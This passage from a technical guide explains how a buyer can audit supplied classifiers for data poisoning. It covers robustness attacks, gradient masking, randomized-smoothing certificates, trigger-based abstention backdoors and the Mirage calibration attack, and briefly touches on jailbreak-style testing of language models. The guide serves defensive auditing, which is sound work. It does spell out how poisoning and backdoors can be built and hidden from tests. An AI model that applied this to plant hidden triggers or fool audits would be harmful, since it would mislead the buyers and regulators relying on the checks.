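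Tao and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model of the data. Each input has one strong feature, whose average is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the label, and many weak features, whose averages are only $+\eta$ or $-\eta$. Together, the weak features predict the label well. An attacker who can shift every feature by $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is larger than $\eta$, can reverse the sign of all the weak features' averages. Adversarial training against shifts of size $\epsilon$ in effect subtracts $\epsilon$ from each feature's usefulness. This makes the weak features useless, so the model learns to ignore them.

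The poisoning strengthens every feature by $\epsilon$ in the training data. After adversarial training subtracts $\epsilon$, each weak feature still has its original value $\eta$, and the model uses it. Real inputs lack the added strength, so an attack reverses the weak features just as it would in an ordinary model.

For example, suppose $\eta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, with 1,200 weak features and random variation with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every feature. A model that uses only the strong feature and a model that uses all the features both have a clean accuracy above 99.9%. The formulas that Tao and colleagues derive give an accuracy under attack of about 99.9% for the first model and less than 0.1% for the second.

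They prove that adversarial training against changes of $2\epsilon$ is always enough to counter poisoning of size $\epsilon$. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training against changes of 14/255 instead of 8/255 brought accuracy under AutoAttack back to 48.63%, with clean accuracy at 80.00%. A supplier who suspects that their data is poisoned can therefore retrain this way, though the model will lose some accuracy.

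This attacker, too, needs to poison most of the data. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, accuracy under PGD was 43.66%, compared with 50.63% after training on untampered data. With 20% poisoned, it was practically unchanged at 50.56%.

A robustness test cannot distinguish a poisoned model from a clean one if the attack is strong enough to make both fail completely. In the same paper, Tao and colleagues also trained ordinary networks, without adversarial training, on clean data and on five kinds of poisoned data, and all six had an accuracy of exactly 0% under PGD at 8/255. The clean network's accuracy on unaltered images was 94.23%, while the untampered ResNet18 in *Deferred Poisoning* reached only 81% on the same benchmark. This suggests that He and colleagues did not train their networks especially well, and it is unclear whether their attack is equally strong against better-trained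 ones.

### Wrong labels

An attacker can also make a model fragile by mislabelling training examples, without computing any pixel changes. Large networks can fit every training example, including mislabelled ones, and still do well on new inputs, which researchers call benign overfitting. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) argue that it harms robustness. To fit a picture of a cat labelled "dog", a network must also predict "dog" in a small region around that picture. Few test pictures of cats fall inside the region, so clean accuracy hardly changes, but many are close enough for an attack to push them in.

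They prove a version of this. Suppose the inputs fall into $k$ equally likely clusters, each with one true label, and each training label is wrong with probability $\eta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any classifier that fits all $m$ training labels can be fooled on every input by a change no larger than a cluster's diameter, provided that

$$m \ge \frac{k}{\eta}\log\frac{k}{\delta}.$$

With 100 clusters, 1% of labels wrong and $\delta = 5\%$, this comes to about 76,000 training examples. Each cluster then holds 7.6 mislabelled examples on average, so every cluster very likely has at least one.

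Real images don't form such tidy clusters. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) proves a similar result without that assumption, but they estimate that it would need more than $10^{784}$ training images to explain the fragility seen on MNIST with 50,000. They also prove that the guarantee can't be made much better for arbitrary classifiers. The theory shows how wrong labels can cause fragility, but the evidence that they do so at realistic dataset sizes comes from experiments.

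In one experiment, Sanyal and colleagues built a two-class problem by adding random noise to one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, flipped some of the 4,000 training labels, and trained a network until it fitted them all. At one noise level, test error stayed close to zero over a range of flipping rates while error under PGD attack rose steeply. On the full MNIST dataset, both errors grew with the share of random labels, but error under attack grew much faster. In the two-class problem, the images that fooled the network clustered around mislabelled training examples of the opposite class, as the theory predicts.

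A supplier with a fragile model may blame ordinary labelling mistakes. Paleka and Sanyal tested this with a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators got about 9% of the labels wrong. A network that fitted the human labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, while random errors at the same rate did clearly more harm. They think this is because people tend to mislabel unusual pictures, which have few neighbours for an attack to exploit. Human error is therefore a weak explanation for fragility, at least on this dataset. But the buyer can't infer malice, because a bug that scrambles labels at random could do the same damage. Paleka and Sanyal prove that random flips are nearly as harmful as the worst flips an attacker could choose, given input changes twice as large and a somewhat bigger training set.

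A buyer who has the training data can look for such labels by inspecting the examples that an adversarially trained network fails to fit. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, such a network failed to fit 997 training examples, and 994 of them had random labels. The search is therefore efficient but incomplete. About 9,000 of the 60,000 training images had random labels, so the network must have fitted most of them.

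### Running the tests

The first test should be random noise, because it needs only labels and takes minutes. The buyer adds noise of several strengths to his test images and compares how much accuracy the model loses with how much his reference models lose. The poisoned networks in *Deferred Poisoning* would have failed this test, since on CIFAR-10 they did worse than the untampered networks under all four kinds of noise that He and colleagues tried.

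A model that passes may still be fragile. In the inequality above, an attack can choose the direction with the largest curvature, while random noise spreads over all directions. If the input has $d$ features and the slope is zero, a random change $h$ raises the loss by roughly

$$\frac{\|h\|^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_d}{d},$$

which depends on the average curvature. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features. If the loss is steep in only one direction, random noise raises it on average by 1/3,072 of what an attack of the same length achieves.

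PGD, short for projected gradient descent, looks for the bad directions. Starting from a random point within the allowed distance $\epsilon$ of the image, it repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^t),y)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which each pixel must move to raise the loss. At each step, the attack moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in that direction, and $\Pi$ limits the pixel's total change to $\epsilon$. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 steps with $\alpha = \epsilon/4$ and three random starts, and counted an image as robust only if the model classified it correctly after all three attacks. These are reasonable starting settings. If doubling the number of steps or starts lowers robust accuracy further, the attack was too weak and the buyer should keep increasing the number.

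A one-step attack such as FGSM, which moves each pixel once by the full amount, saves time but can understate the damage from poisoning. On the CIFAR-10 models of Tao and colleagues, the gap between the untampered and the poisoned model was 8.7 points under FGSM and 13.0 under 20-step PGD. With a small test set, a buyer might notice the larger gap but miss the smaller one.

The next test after PGD is AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines two versions of PGD with FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. All its settings are fixed in advance, which is useful in a contract because neither side can tune the attack to get the result it wants.

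An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 40 of 100 images, and 30 of those images are the same. Either attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they give 50%. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 models that others had designed to be robust, and got a lower figure than the original in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. AutoAttack was still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, when *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) appeared in September 2026.

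The size of the allowed change needs as much thought as the choice of attack. Most published results use 8/255, which suits adversarially trained models. Hesse and colleagues found that AutoAttack left nearly all other models with an accuracy below 0.1, and chose weaker attacks for their comparison. The buyer can keep AutoAttack and use smaller changes instead. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, which also shows how quickly each model's accuracy falls as the changes grow. For a given type of model, the most informative sizes are those at which the reference models have intermediate accuracy, which leaves room for a lower score.

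The buyer should report robust accuracy for each class separately, because the overall figure can hide the collapse of a rare class. Some classes are harder to defend than others even in a clean model, so the buyer should compare each class with the same class in the reference models. Testing by class takes more images than researchers often use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes running AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model. At a robust accuracy near 50%, that gives a standard error of 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect the 11.5-point fall in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Tao and colleagues. With ten equal classes, though, each class has about 102 images and a standard error of 5 points. The buyer might run AutoAttack on a thousand images for the overall figure and use PGD, which needs less compute per image, on a larger sample for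 the class results.

### When gradients mislead

PGD uses the model's gradient to find its attack, so it can miss a model's fragility when the gradient is uninformative. For example, a model might round every pixel to the nearest multiple of ten before classifying the image. Rounding usually erases a tiny change to a pixel, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started. The model looks robust, but a change that moves several pixels across a rounding threshold may still fool it. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

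A dishonest supplier could mask gradients on purpose to hide a fragile model, but masking can also arise by accident. *Auto-ART* cites work showing that TRADES, a well-established variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and other settings.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five warning signs, all of them results that should not occur if the gradients are sound:

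- A one-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to gradients does more damage than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries near an input, finds a change that fools the model where gradient attacks find none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't increase the damage.

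*Deferred Poisoning* shows the first of these signs. At 1/255, one-step FGSM left a lower accuracy than PGD in every comparison. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.65 under FGSM and 0.71 under PGD for the untampered network, and 0.14 and 0.21 for the poisoned one. Masking by the poison is an unlikely cause, because the untampered networks show the same pattern. It is more likely that PGD ran with too few or badly chosen steps. If so, the true robust accuracies are lower than the PGD figures. The poisoned networks are probably still more fragile, because the results with FGSM, DeepFool and random noise all show this. But He and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

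A model that shows none of the five signs may still not be robust. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, and later work found exceptions. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examines a defence that adds random noise inside the network. The defence showed none of the signs, but it failed once the attack averaged the gradient over many runs. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defended models whose robustness earlier tests had overestimated for a different reason, and checking for the five signs missed all four. If a delivered model contains any randomness, the buyer should always average the gradients over many runs.

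The best cross-check is an attack that doesn't use gradients. AutoAttack already includes one, Square Attack, but the buyer should look at its result separately. He should suspect masking if Square Attack succeeds much more often on the delivered model than on the reference models, counting only images where PGD failed. He can also run PGD on a reference model and try the resulting images on the delivered one, since images that fool one network often fool another. This works even when a hosted model returns only labels. The buyer should use the lowest accuracy found under any of these attacks. It is still an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, whereas a certified radius gives a lower limit.

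Suppliers may offer quicker measurements in place of attacks. Durgule tested two of them on small networks trained to recognise clothing: how the loss grows during a PGD attack, and how steady the gradient's direction stays. Both looked much the same in adversarially trained models whose robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before the model fails distinguished the models better, but counting those steps requires running the attack. *Auto-ART* mentions a score based on how well a network separates the classes internally, which takes about a thirtieth as long as PGD. Such a score could help a buyer choose which models to test first.

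Measuring curvature directly could help catch an attack that works by raising it, but can miss other backdoors. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) proves for a simplified model of wide networks that some backdoors remain effective while adding almost no curvature, so neither low curvature nor good robust accuracy rules out a hidden trigger.

### Language models

These tests assume that inputs can change by tiny amounts, as pixels can, but even the smallest edit to text replaces a character or a word and may alter the meaning. For a language model that classifies text, testers instead introduce typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases that a human reader would treat as meaning the same, and count how often the label changes. For a model that writes free text, they usually look for prompts that make it break its rules, by hand or with an automated search, and report the share of attempts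 that succeed. There is no agreed measure of distance between prompts equivalent to $\epsilon$, so a result holds only for the attacks used and the effort put into them. This makes the comparison with reference models more important, and the buyer should give every model the same attacks and the same number of attempts.

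## Measuring certified radii class by class

PGD and AutoAttack can miss a change that alters the model's label for an image, but no such change exists within the image's certified radius. Randomized smoothing, the method used to compute the radii in this section, uses only the model's labels, so gradient masking can't affect it. But poisoning can shrink the radii, and it can target a single class.

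### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, using the labels that an ordinary classifier $f$, called the base classifier, gives them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, write the resulting smoothed classifier as

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\left(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\right), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

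The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise typically shifts a value by tens of steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

The proof works because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the votes can't change. Let $p_A$ be the share of noisy copies that receive the top label. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier with this share would be the easiest to fool. It has a straight decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. After a change of length $r$, the top label's share under that classifier is

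$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The share stays above one half, and the label therefore stays the same, as long as $r$ is smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Any other base classifier with the same share does at least as well, so $R$ is a certified radius whatever is inside $f$.

Suppose the noise level is 0.25 and the smoothed classifier labels two photographs of ships correctly, so both count equally toward clean accuracy. For one photograph, 99% of the noisy copies receive the label "ship", so its certified radius is 0.25 × 2.326 = 0.58. For the other, 80% do, so its radius is 0.25 × 0.842 = 0.21.

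These radii are straight-line distances, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by one brightness step gives a distance of 0.217. A radius of 0.58 therefore covers every change of up to two steps per value, while a radius of 0.21 is slightly too small to cover every change of one step. Changes of up to 8/255 per value, the usual limit, can reach a distance of 1.74, so certificates with radii of 0.21 or 0.58 can't confirm a model's robust accuracy at that limit.

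A longer formula, $R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$, also uses the share $p_B$ of the runner-up label. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the short formula never gives a larger radius than the long one, and that the long one can certify an image even when the top label gets less than half the votes. Either is valid, but a buyer who uses one formula for the delivered model and the other for the reference models will find differences caused by the formulas rather than the models.

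Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure classifies 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the top label, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that label comes up. It replaces $p_A$ with a lower bound whose probability of being too high is at most $\alpha$, usually 0.001. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, about one certificate might be false in a test of 1,000 images.

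The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all $n$ copies receive the same label, the lower bound is only $\alpha^{1/n}$, so no measured radius can exceed

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

| Noisy copies per image | Largest measurable radius | Radius when 99% of copies agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

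The table is for a noise level of 0.25 and an error probability of 0.001. With 1,000 copies, the certified radius of an image whose true radius fell from 0.9 to 0.7 would probably change little.

### Shrinking the radii of one class

In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) showed, they believe for the first time, that poisoning with correctly labelled data can substantially weaken these guarantees. Their attack alters the training images of a single class. On CIFAR-10 it changes each pixel value by at most 0.03, or about eight brightness steps, which is hard to see.

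They state the attacker's problem as a two-level optimisation:

$$\min_{u}\; R(\theta^{*}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\, L(D\cup u;\,\theta).$$

The inner level is the victim's training, which finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize the loss on both the untouched data $D$ and the altered images $u$. The outer level chooses $u$ to minimize the target class's average certified radius (ACR) after that training. ACR is the mean radius over test inputs, with wrong or withheld answers counted as zero. Mehra and colleagues did not attempt ImageNet because the computation is heavy.

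The attacker has to plan for the victim's training method. When Mehra and colleagues optimised poison against ordinary training, it cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 ships from 92.71% to 0.36% in a network trained that way. In a network trained on noisy images, the same poison lowered accuracy on ships only from 88.84% to 88.38%.

They also solved a simple case exactly, which shows how poisoned points with correct labels can do harm. Take two classes on a line, with a training method that puts the boundary halfway between the class averages. If the averages are −1 and +1, the boundary is at 0. An attacker who shifts the negative training points by −0.2 moves the boundary to −0.1. Real inputs haven't moved, so the radius of a negative input at −1 falls from 1.0 to 0.9, while the radius of a positive input at +1 rises from 1.0 to 1.1. As long as the model still classifies every input correctly, the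 average radius over both classes is unchanged, so a buyer who looks only at that average won't see the damage.

For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. Mehra and colleagues tried three training methods designed for smoothing. Gaussian augmentation trains on noisy images, MACER adds a loss term that favours larger radii, and SmoothAdv trains on images altered to fool the smoothed classifier. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 ships at a noise level of 0.25, averaged over five training runs and measured on 500 test images.

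| Training method | ACR of ships, untampered → poisoned | Certified accuracy on ships (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.521 → 0.059 | 85.76 → 26.84 |
| MACER | 0.593 → 0.379 | 83.84 → 72.41 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.504 → 0.271 | 78.76 → 55.78 |

Certified accuracy here is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius above zero. On ships, this is practically the model's clean accuracy, except that abstentions count as errors.

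With ten equal classes, and assuming the other nine don't change, the MACER model's overall accuracy falls by (83.84 − 72.41)/10, or about 1.1 percentage points, and its overall ACR falls by only 0.02. These drops are small because each class contributes a tenth of the overall figure. Under Gaussian augmentation, the same calculation gives an accuracy loss of 5.9 points, which even an accuracy-only audit with a few reference models might catch.

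Class-level accuracy reveals part of the harm. With MACER, accuracy on ships fell by 14% of its original value and ACR by 36%. The mismatch was larger on handwritten digits. With Gaussian augmentation at a noise level of 0.5, the ACR of the digit 8 fell by half, from 1.481 to 0.733, while accuracy fell from 99.16% to 90.68%. That model would still have met a contract requiring 90% accuracy in every class.

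For detection alone, though, class accuracy works nearly as well as the radii. With five untampered MACER models as references, the buyer could set thresholds using the formula based on Student's t-distribution. If the spreads that Mehra and colleagues report are standard deviations and the scores follow a bell curve, the threshold for ships would be an ACR of 0.476 or an accuracy of 78.6%. About four in five poisoned models would fail on ACR, and about three in four on accuracy. Some would pass either test because poisoned models vary so much from run to run.

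Mehra and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifiers trained with Gaussian augmentation, because a smaller certified radius could mean only that the proof had become weaker. On 100 ship images, PGD needed an average change of 1.754 to fool the untampered models and 0.132 to fool the poisoned ones, so the models themselves had become more fragile.

The number of noisy copies also affects this comparison. For the digit 8 at a noise level of 0.25, SmoothAdv models had an ACR of 0.896 without poisoning and 0.672 with it. With 1,000 copies per image, neither figure could have exceeded 0.62, and the gap would have been smaller.

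One of the paper's controls shows that a low ACR doesn't prove an attack. Mehra and colleagues also trained models on ship images with a faint watermark, limited to the same size of change as the poison but not optimised to do harm. With MACER at a noise level of 0.25, the watermark alone lowered the ACR of ships from 0.593 to 0.486, half the effect of the poison. At a noise level of 0.5 it raised ACR slightly, so the effect isn't consistent. Still, a stock-photo logo that appears by chance on one class of training images might cause a noticeable drop.

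The attack worked across target classes, training methods and network depths. Mehra and colleagues attacked each of the ten classes in both datasets and reduced the ACR of every one. Poison optimised against one training method also harmed models trained with the others, and poison made with a 20-layer network harmed networks with 56 and 110 layers. The same group ran all of these further tests, using small images.

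Later work on defences has mostly addressed other attacks. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) add noise to every training image, then remove it with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by stripping noise away. This is meant to erase the attacker's small changes too. In their tests it cut the success rates of seven attacks to between 0% and 16%, but those attacks make a model misclassify chosen inputs and don't target its certified radii.

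Their guarantee is also far too small to cover an attack on a whole class. It holds only up to a limit on the sum of the changes to all training images, and at a noise level of 1.0, with 10,000 trained models and the usual error probability, that limit can't exceed about 3.2. Changing every value in a single CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 adds 1.66 to the sum, and each class has 5,000 training images. The denoising might still work in practice against the attack of Mehra and colleagues, but that needs testing. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (October 2026) aims to give guarantees against more kinds of attacker by randomising the training data in several steps.

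### Why the average certified radius can mislead

Measuring ACR separately for each class keeps the other nine classes from hiding the damage, but ACR has other faults. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should stop using it.

Their main objection is that ACR rewards improvement on easy images far more than on hard ones. Raising the top label's share of the votes from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. To show the extent of this bias, Sun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models that concentrated on easy images and discarded the hard ones partway through training. The table compares these models with ones trained using ordinary Gaussian augmentation at a noise level of 0.5.

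| Share of test images correct with at least this radius | Gaussian augmentation (%) | Training on easy images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7 | 59.3 |
| 0.25 | 57.6 | 54.8 |
| 0.50 | 45.7 | 49.6 |
| 1.00 | 23.7 | 38.9 |
| 1.50 | 9.4 | 29.0 |
| *ACR* | *0.562* | *0.760* |

The second model's ACR is 35% higher, yet it misclassifies almost a tenth more of the test images. A supplier who had to meet an ACR target could give up on difficult inputs in the same way, without poisoning anything. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns certain faces.

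The ranking of two models by ACR can depend on how many noisy copies the tester uses. Sun and colleagues compare two models on a problem with two equally common classes, at a noise level of 1. One model gives every input the same label, so it is right half the time and always reaches the cap. The other gives every input the correct label, with 90% of the votes.

| Noisy copies | ACR, same label for everything | ACR, 90% of votes on every input |
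|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Above 200 copies, the useless model keeps the higher average certified radius (ACR). Given enough copies, such a model's ACR can provably grow without limit. Computing ACR separately for each class exposes this model, because its ACR on one of the two classes is zero.

The split doesn't help when the damage falls on part of a class. Suppose all of 100 ship photographs have a vote share of 0.80, which gives an ACR of 0.21 at a noise level of 0.25. If 50 of them instead have a share of 0.954 and the model gets the other 50 wrong, the ACR is still 0.21. The buyer should therefore compare the whole distribution of radii in each class, using the share of the class that the model labels correctly with a radius of at least 0, 0.25, 0.5 and so on, as in the table of Sun and colleagues. With 500 images per class,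 a share near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues propose a similar comparison that uses vote shares from 100,000 copies instead of radii. One model is better than another if, for every threshold from one half upwards, it has more images above the threshold. This ranking doesn't depend on the number of copies a later tester uses. If the curves cross, neither model is better overall, and the buyer must decide which radius matters for his application. That decision also belongs in the plan he writes before the test. The thresholds must allow for the number of comparisons, since ten classes at four radii make forty.

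Smoothing can shrink a class's certified radii even in a clean model. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses classes that occupy a narrow region of the input space. As the noise level rises, more noisy copies of an input fall outside the region, until the class has no certified radius left. The class-by-class comparison with the reference models must therefore use one noise level.

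### Poisoning that forces a system to withhold answers

Some deployed systems compute a certificate for each input and, if it fails, withhold the model's answer and use a fallback, such as a human reviewer. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) showed that an attacker can poison the training data to force this fallback on demand. The attacker adds examples equal to 1% of the training set, and the resulting model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, a small white square in the corner of the image. The trigger is meant to make certification fail, whether or not the predicted label is right.

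The table shows the share of handwritten digits that could be certified against changes of up to 0.02 per pixel.

| Training method | Ordinary inputs (%), untampered → poisoned | Inputs with the trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5 → 86.6 | 88.3 → 15.6 |
| Adversarial | 92.1 → 91.5 | 92.3 → 15.7 |
| Designed for certification | 97.3 → 97.2 | 97.2 → 33.8 |

With ordinary training, the share of triggered inputs that need the fallback rises from about 12% to 84%, which multiplies the workload by seven. Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store whose reviewers could no longer keep up with submissions, and a car that hands control back to its driver at every marked traffic sign. In another experiment with the same settings, only 3.5% of triggered digits were certified, so the size of the drop in certified inputs varies.

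A buyer who measures certified robustness on ordinary test inputs will usually miss this attack. On traffic signs, however, the certified share of ordinary inputs fell from 62.5% to 56.4% among adversarially trained networks, a drop that a comparison with reference models might detect. A supplier who controls the training can hide the attack better. In one such experiment, accuracy on triggered digits stayed at 98.6% while the certified share at the largest change size fell to zero.

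Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences against hidden triggers. Two detectors found nothing, because they look for a trigger that pushes inputs towards one label. The third defence, removing inactive parts of the network, raised the certified share of triggered digits to 38% at best. A buyer can limit the damage by planning enough fallback capacity for a sudden surge in withheld answers and by monitoring their rate after deployment.

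These experiments used certifiers that calculate bounds layer by layer through the network, not randomized smoothing. Lorenz and colleagues think smoothing is probably vulnerable too, but they did not test it. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can also make a smoothed classifier abstain without any poisoning, by altering an input within the certified radius so that the vote is almost tied.

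### When to skip this check

Certified radii from smoothing are informative only if the supplier trained the base classifier to handle noise. An ordinary network was not trained on images as noisy as those in the vote, so its predictions are inconsistent. Mehra and colleagues found that the ACR for the ship class was close to zero for an ordinarily trained ResNet-20, compared with about 0.5 after Gaussian augmentation. Ordinary reference models would also score near zero, and poisoning could hardly lower the score further. This check is therefore not useful for such a model, and a buyer would do better to rely on attacks.

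The buyer should also skip this measurement if he doesn't intend to use smoothing in practice. The certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier, so they don't cover a product that runs the base classifier once per image to save time. If the supplier hosts the model, the buyer needs the base classifier's label for each noisy copy, because the winning label alone doesn't show how close the vote was.

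Someone can certify an ordinary classifier by putting a noise-removing model in front of it, an approach Sun and colleagues mention in their review of the field. The radii then describe the two models together, so they are relevant only if the buyer deploys both. Layer-by-layer certifiers don't need noise, but they scale poorly to larger networks. When Lorenz and colleagues tried a network with six convolutional layers, still small by current standards, the certifier could not certify a single traffic sign against changes of 0.01, even without poisoning.

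## Testing calibration

A calibration test needs the model's confidence scores but, unlike the robustness tests, doesn't need altered inputs. The test matters most when a system acts on those scores, for example by sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer. Anyone who can shift the scores can then choose which cases the system decides without review.

### The expected calibration error

Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so testers sort them into bins, usually ten or fifteen of equal width. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the expected calibration error (ECE) as

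$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of test inputs, $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of those predictions that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their mean confidence. The table shows the calculation for an invented model with 1,000 test inputs.

| Confidence bin | Inputs | Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
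|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55 | 60 | −5 | 0.5 |
| 60–70% | 100 | 65 | 62 | +3 | 0.3 |
| 70–80% | 150 | 76 | 72 | +4 | 0.6 |
| 80–90% | 250 | 86 | 82 | +4 | 1.0 |
| 90–100% | 400 | 96 | 93 | +3 | 1.2 |

The last column sums to an ECE of 3.6%. The model's mean confidence is 83.3% and its accuracy is 80.7%, so the signed calibration gap is +2.6 points. The signed gap is smaller than the ECE because the model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the others. These errors partly cancel in the signed gap, but ECE uses their absolute values.

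If the supplier lowers the model's confidence in 20 of its correct answers from 96% to 55%, accuracy stays at 80.7%. ECE rises only to 4.6%, and the signed gap falls to +1.8 points. The gap in the lowest bin changes more, from −5.0 to −11.7 points. A buyer who looked at those 20 inputs alone would find a gap of −45 points, because the model is right every time but only 55% confident.

### Changing every confidence at once

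A neural network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. A function called softmax then turns the logits into scores that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit $g_k(x)$ by the same positive number $T$ before this step:

$$f_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{g_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{g_j(x)/T}}.$$

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top softmax score is 0.665 at temperature $T=1$, 0.867 at $T=0.5$ and 0.506 at $T=2$. The first label stays on top each time because dividing all the logits by the same positive number can't change which is largest. Clean accuracy is therefore the same at every temperature, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

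Engineers normally use temperature scaling to improve calibration. Guo and colleagues found that modern networks tend to be overconfident, and that choosing $T$ on held-out data corrects much of this. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives typical ECE values of 8% to 10% before scaling and below 2% after. A supplier could just as easily choose a temperature that makes calibration worse, and an accuracy-only audit could not detect it.

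A wrong temperature does limited harm if the buyer finds it, because the buyer can fit a better one. Fitting a new temperature won't repair a model if someone has changed its confidence for only one group of inputs.

### Lowering confidence for a chosen group

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack, called Mirage. In its example, a lender wants to turn away certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains the model to be unsure about these people, so the system declines to decide and sends them into a long review, and regulators who count refusals see nothing wrong.

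The owner trains the model with its usual loss on everyone outside the target group. Inside the group, a different loss pulls the scores towards a nearly even spread over the $C$ labels. The correct label gets

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C},$$

and every other label gets $(1-\varepsilon)/C$. With 20 labels and $\varepsilon = 0.15$, these come to about 19% for the correct label and 4% for each of the others. The correct label still wins, which preserves accuracy, but its score is low enough for the system to withhold the answer.

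Rabanser and colleagues tried this on five datasets, one of them synthetic. In the other four, they targeted willows in photographs that the model sorts into 20 broad categories (CIFAR-100), white men in face photographs used to predict age (UTKFace), young applicants with low credit scores who wanted home-improvement loans (Credit), and married people in professional jobs in census records (Adult).

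| Dataset | Share of inputs targeted (%) | Accuracy (%), before → after | ECE (%), before → after | Gap in the targeted bin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 5.31 | 97.62 → 97.58 | 3.3 → 9.1 | 37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 83.98 → 83.92 | 6.6 → 18.2 | 58 |
| UTKFace | 22.92 | 56.91 → 56.98 | 6.7 → 17.3 | 33 |
| Credit | 2.16 | 91.71 → 91.78 | 0.9 → 2.9 | 11 |
| Adult | 8.39 | 85.02 → 84.93 | 1.1 → 2.3 | 9 |

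Measuring accuracy separately for each group exposes many other attacks, but not this one. Accuracy on willows was 91.98% before the attack and 92.15% after it.

The CIFAR-100 result for ECE is hard to square with the size of the target. The bin sizes in the ECE formula cancel, leaving

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|\sum_{i\in B_m}(c_i - z_i)\right|,$$

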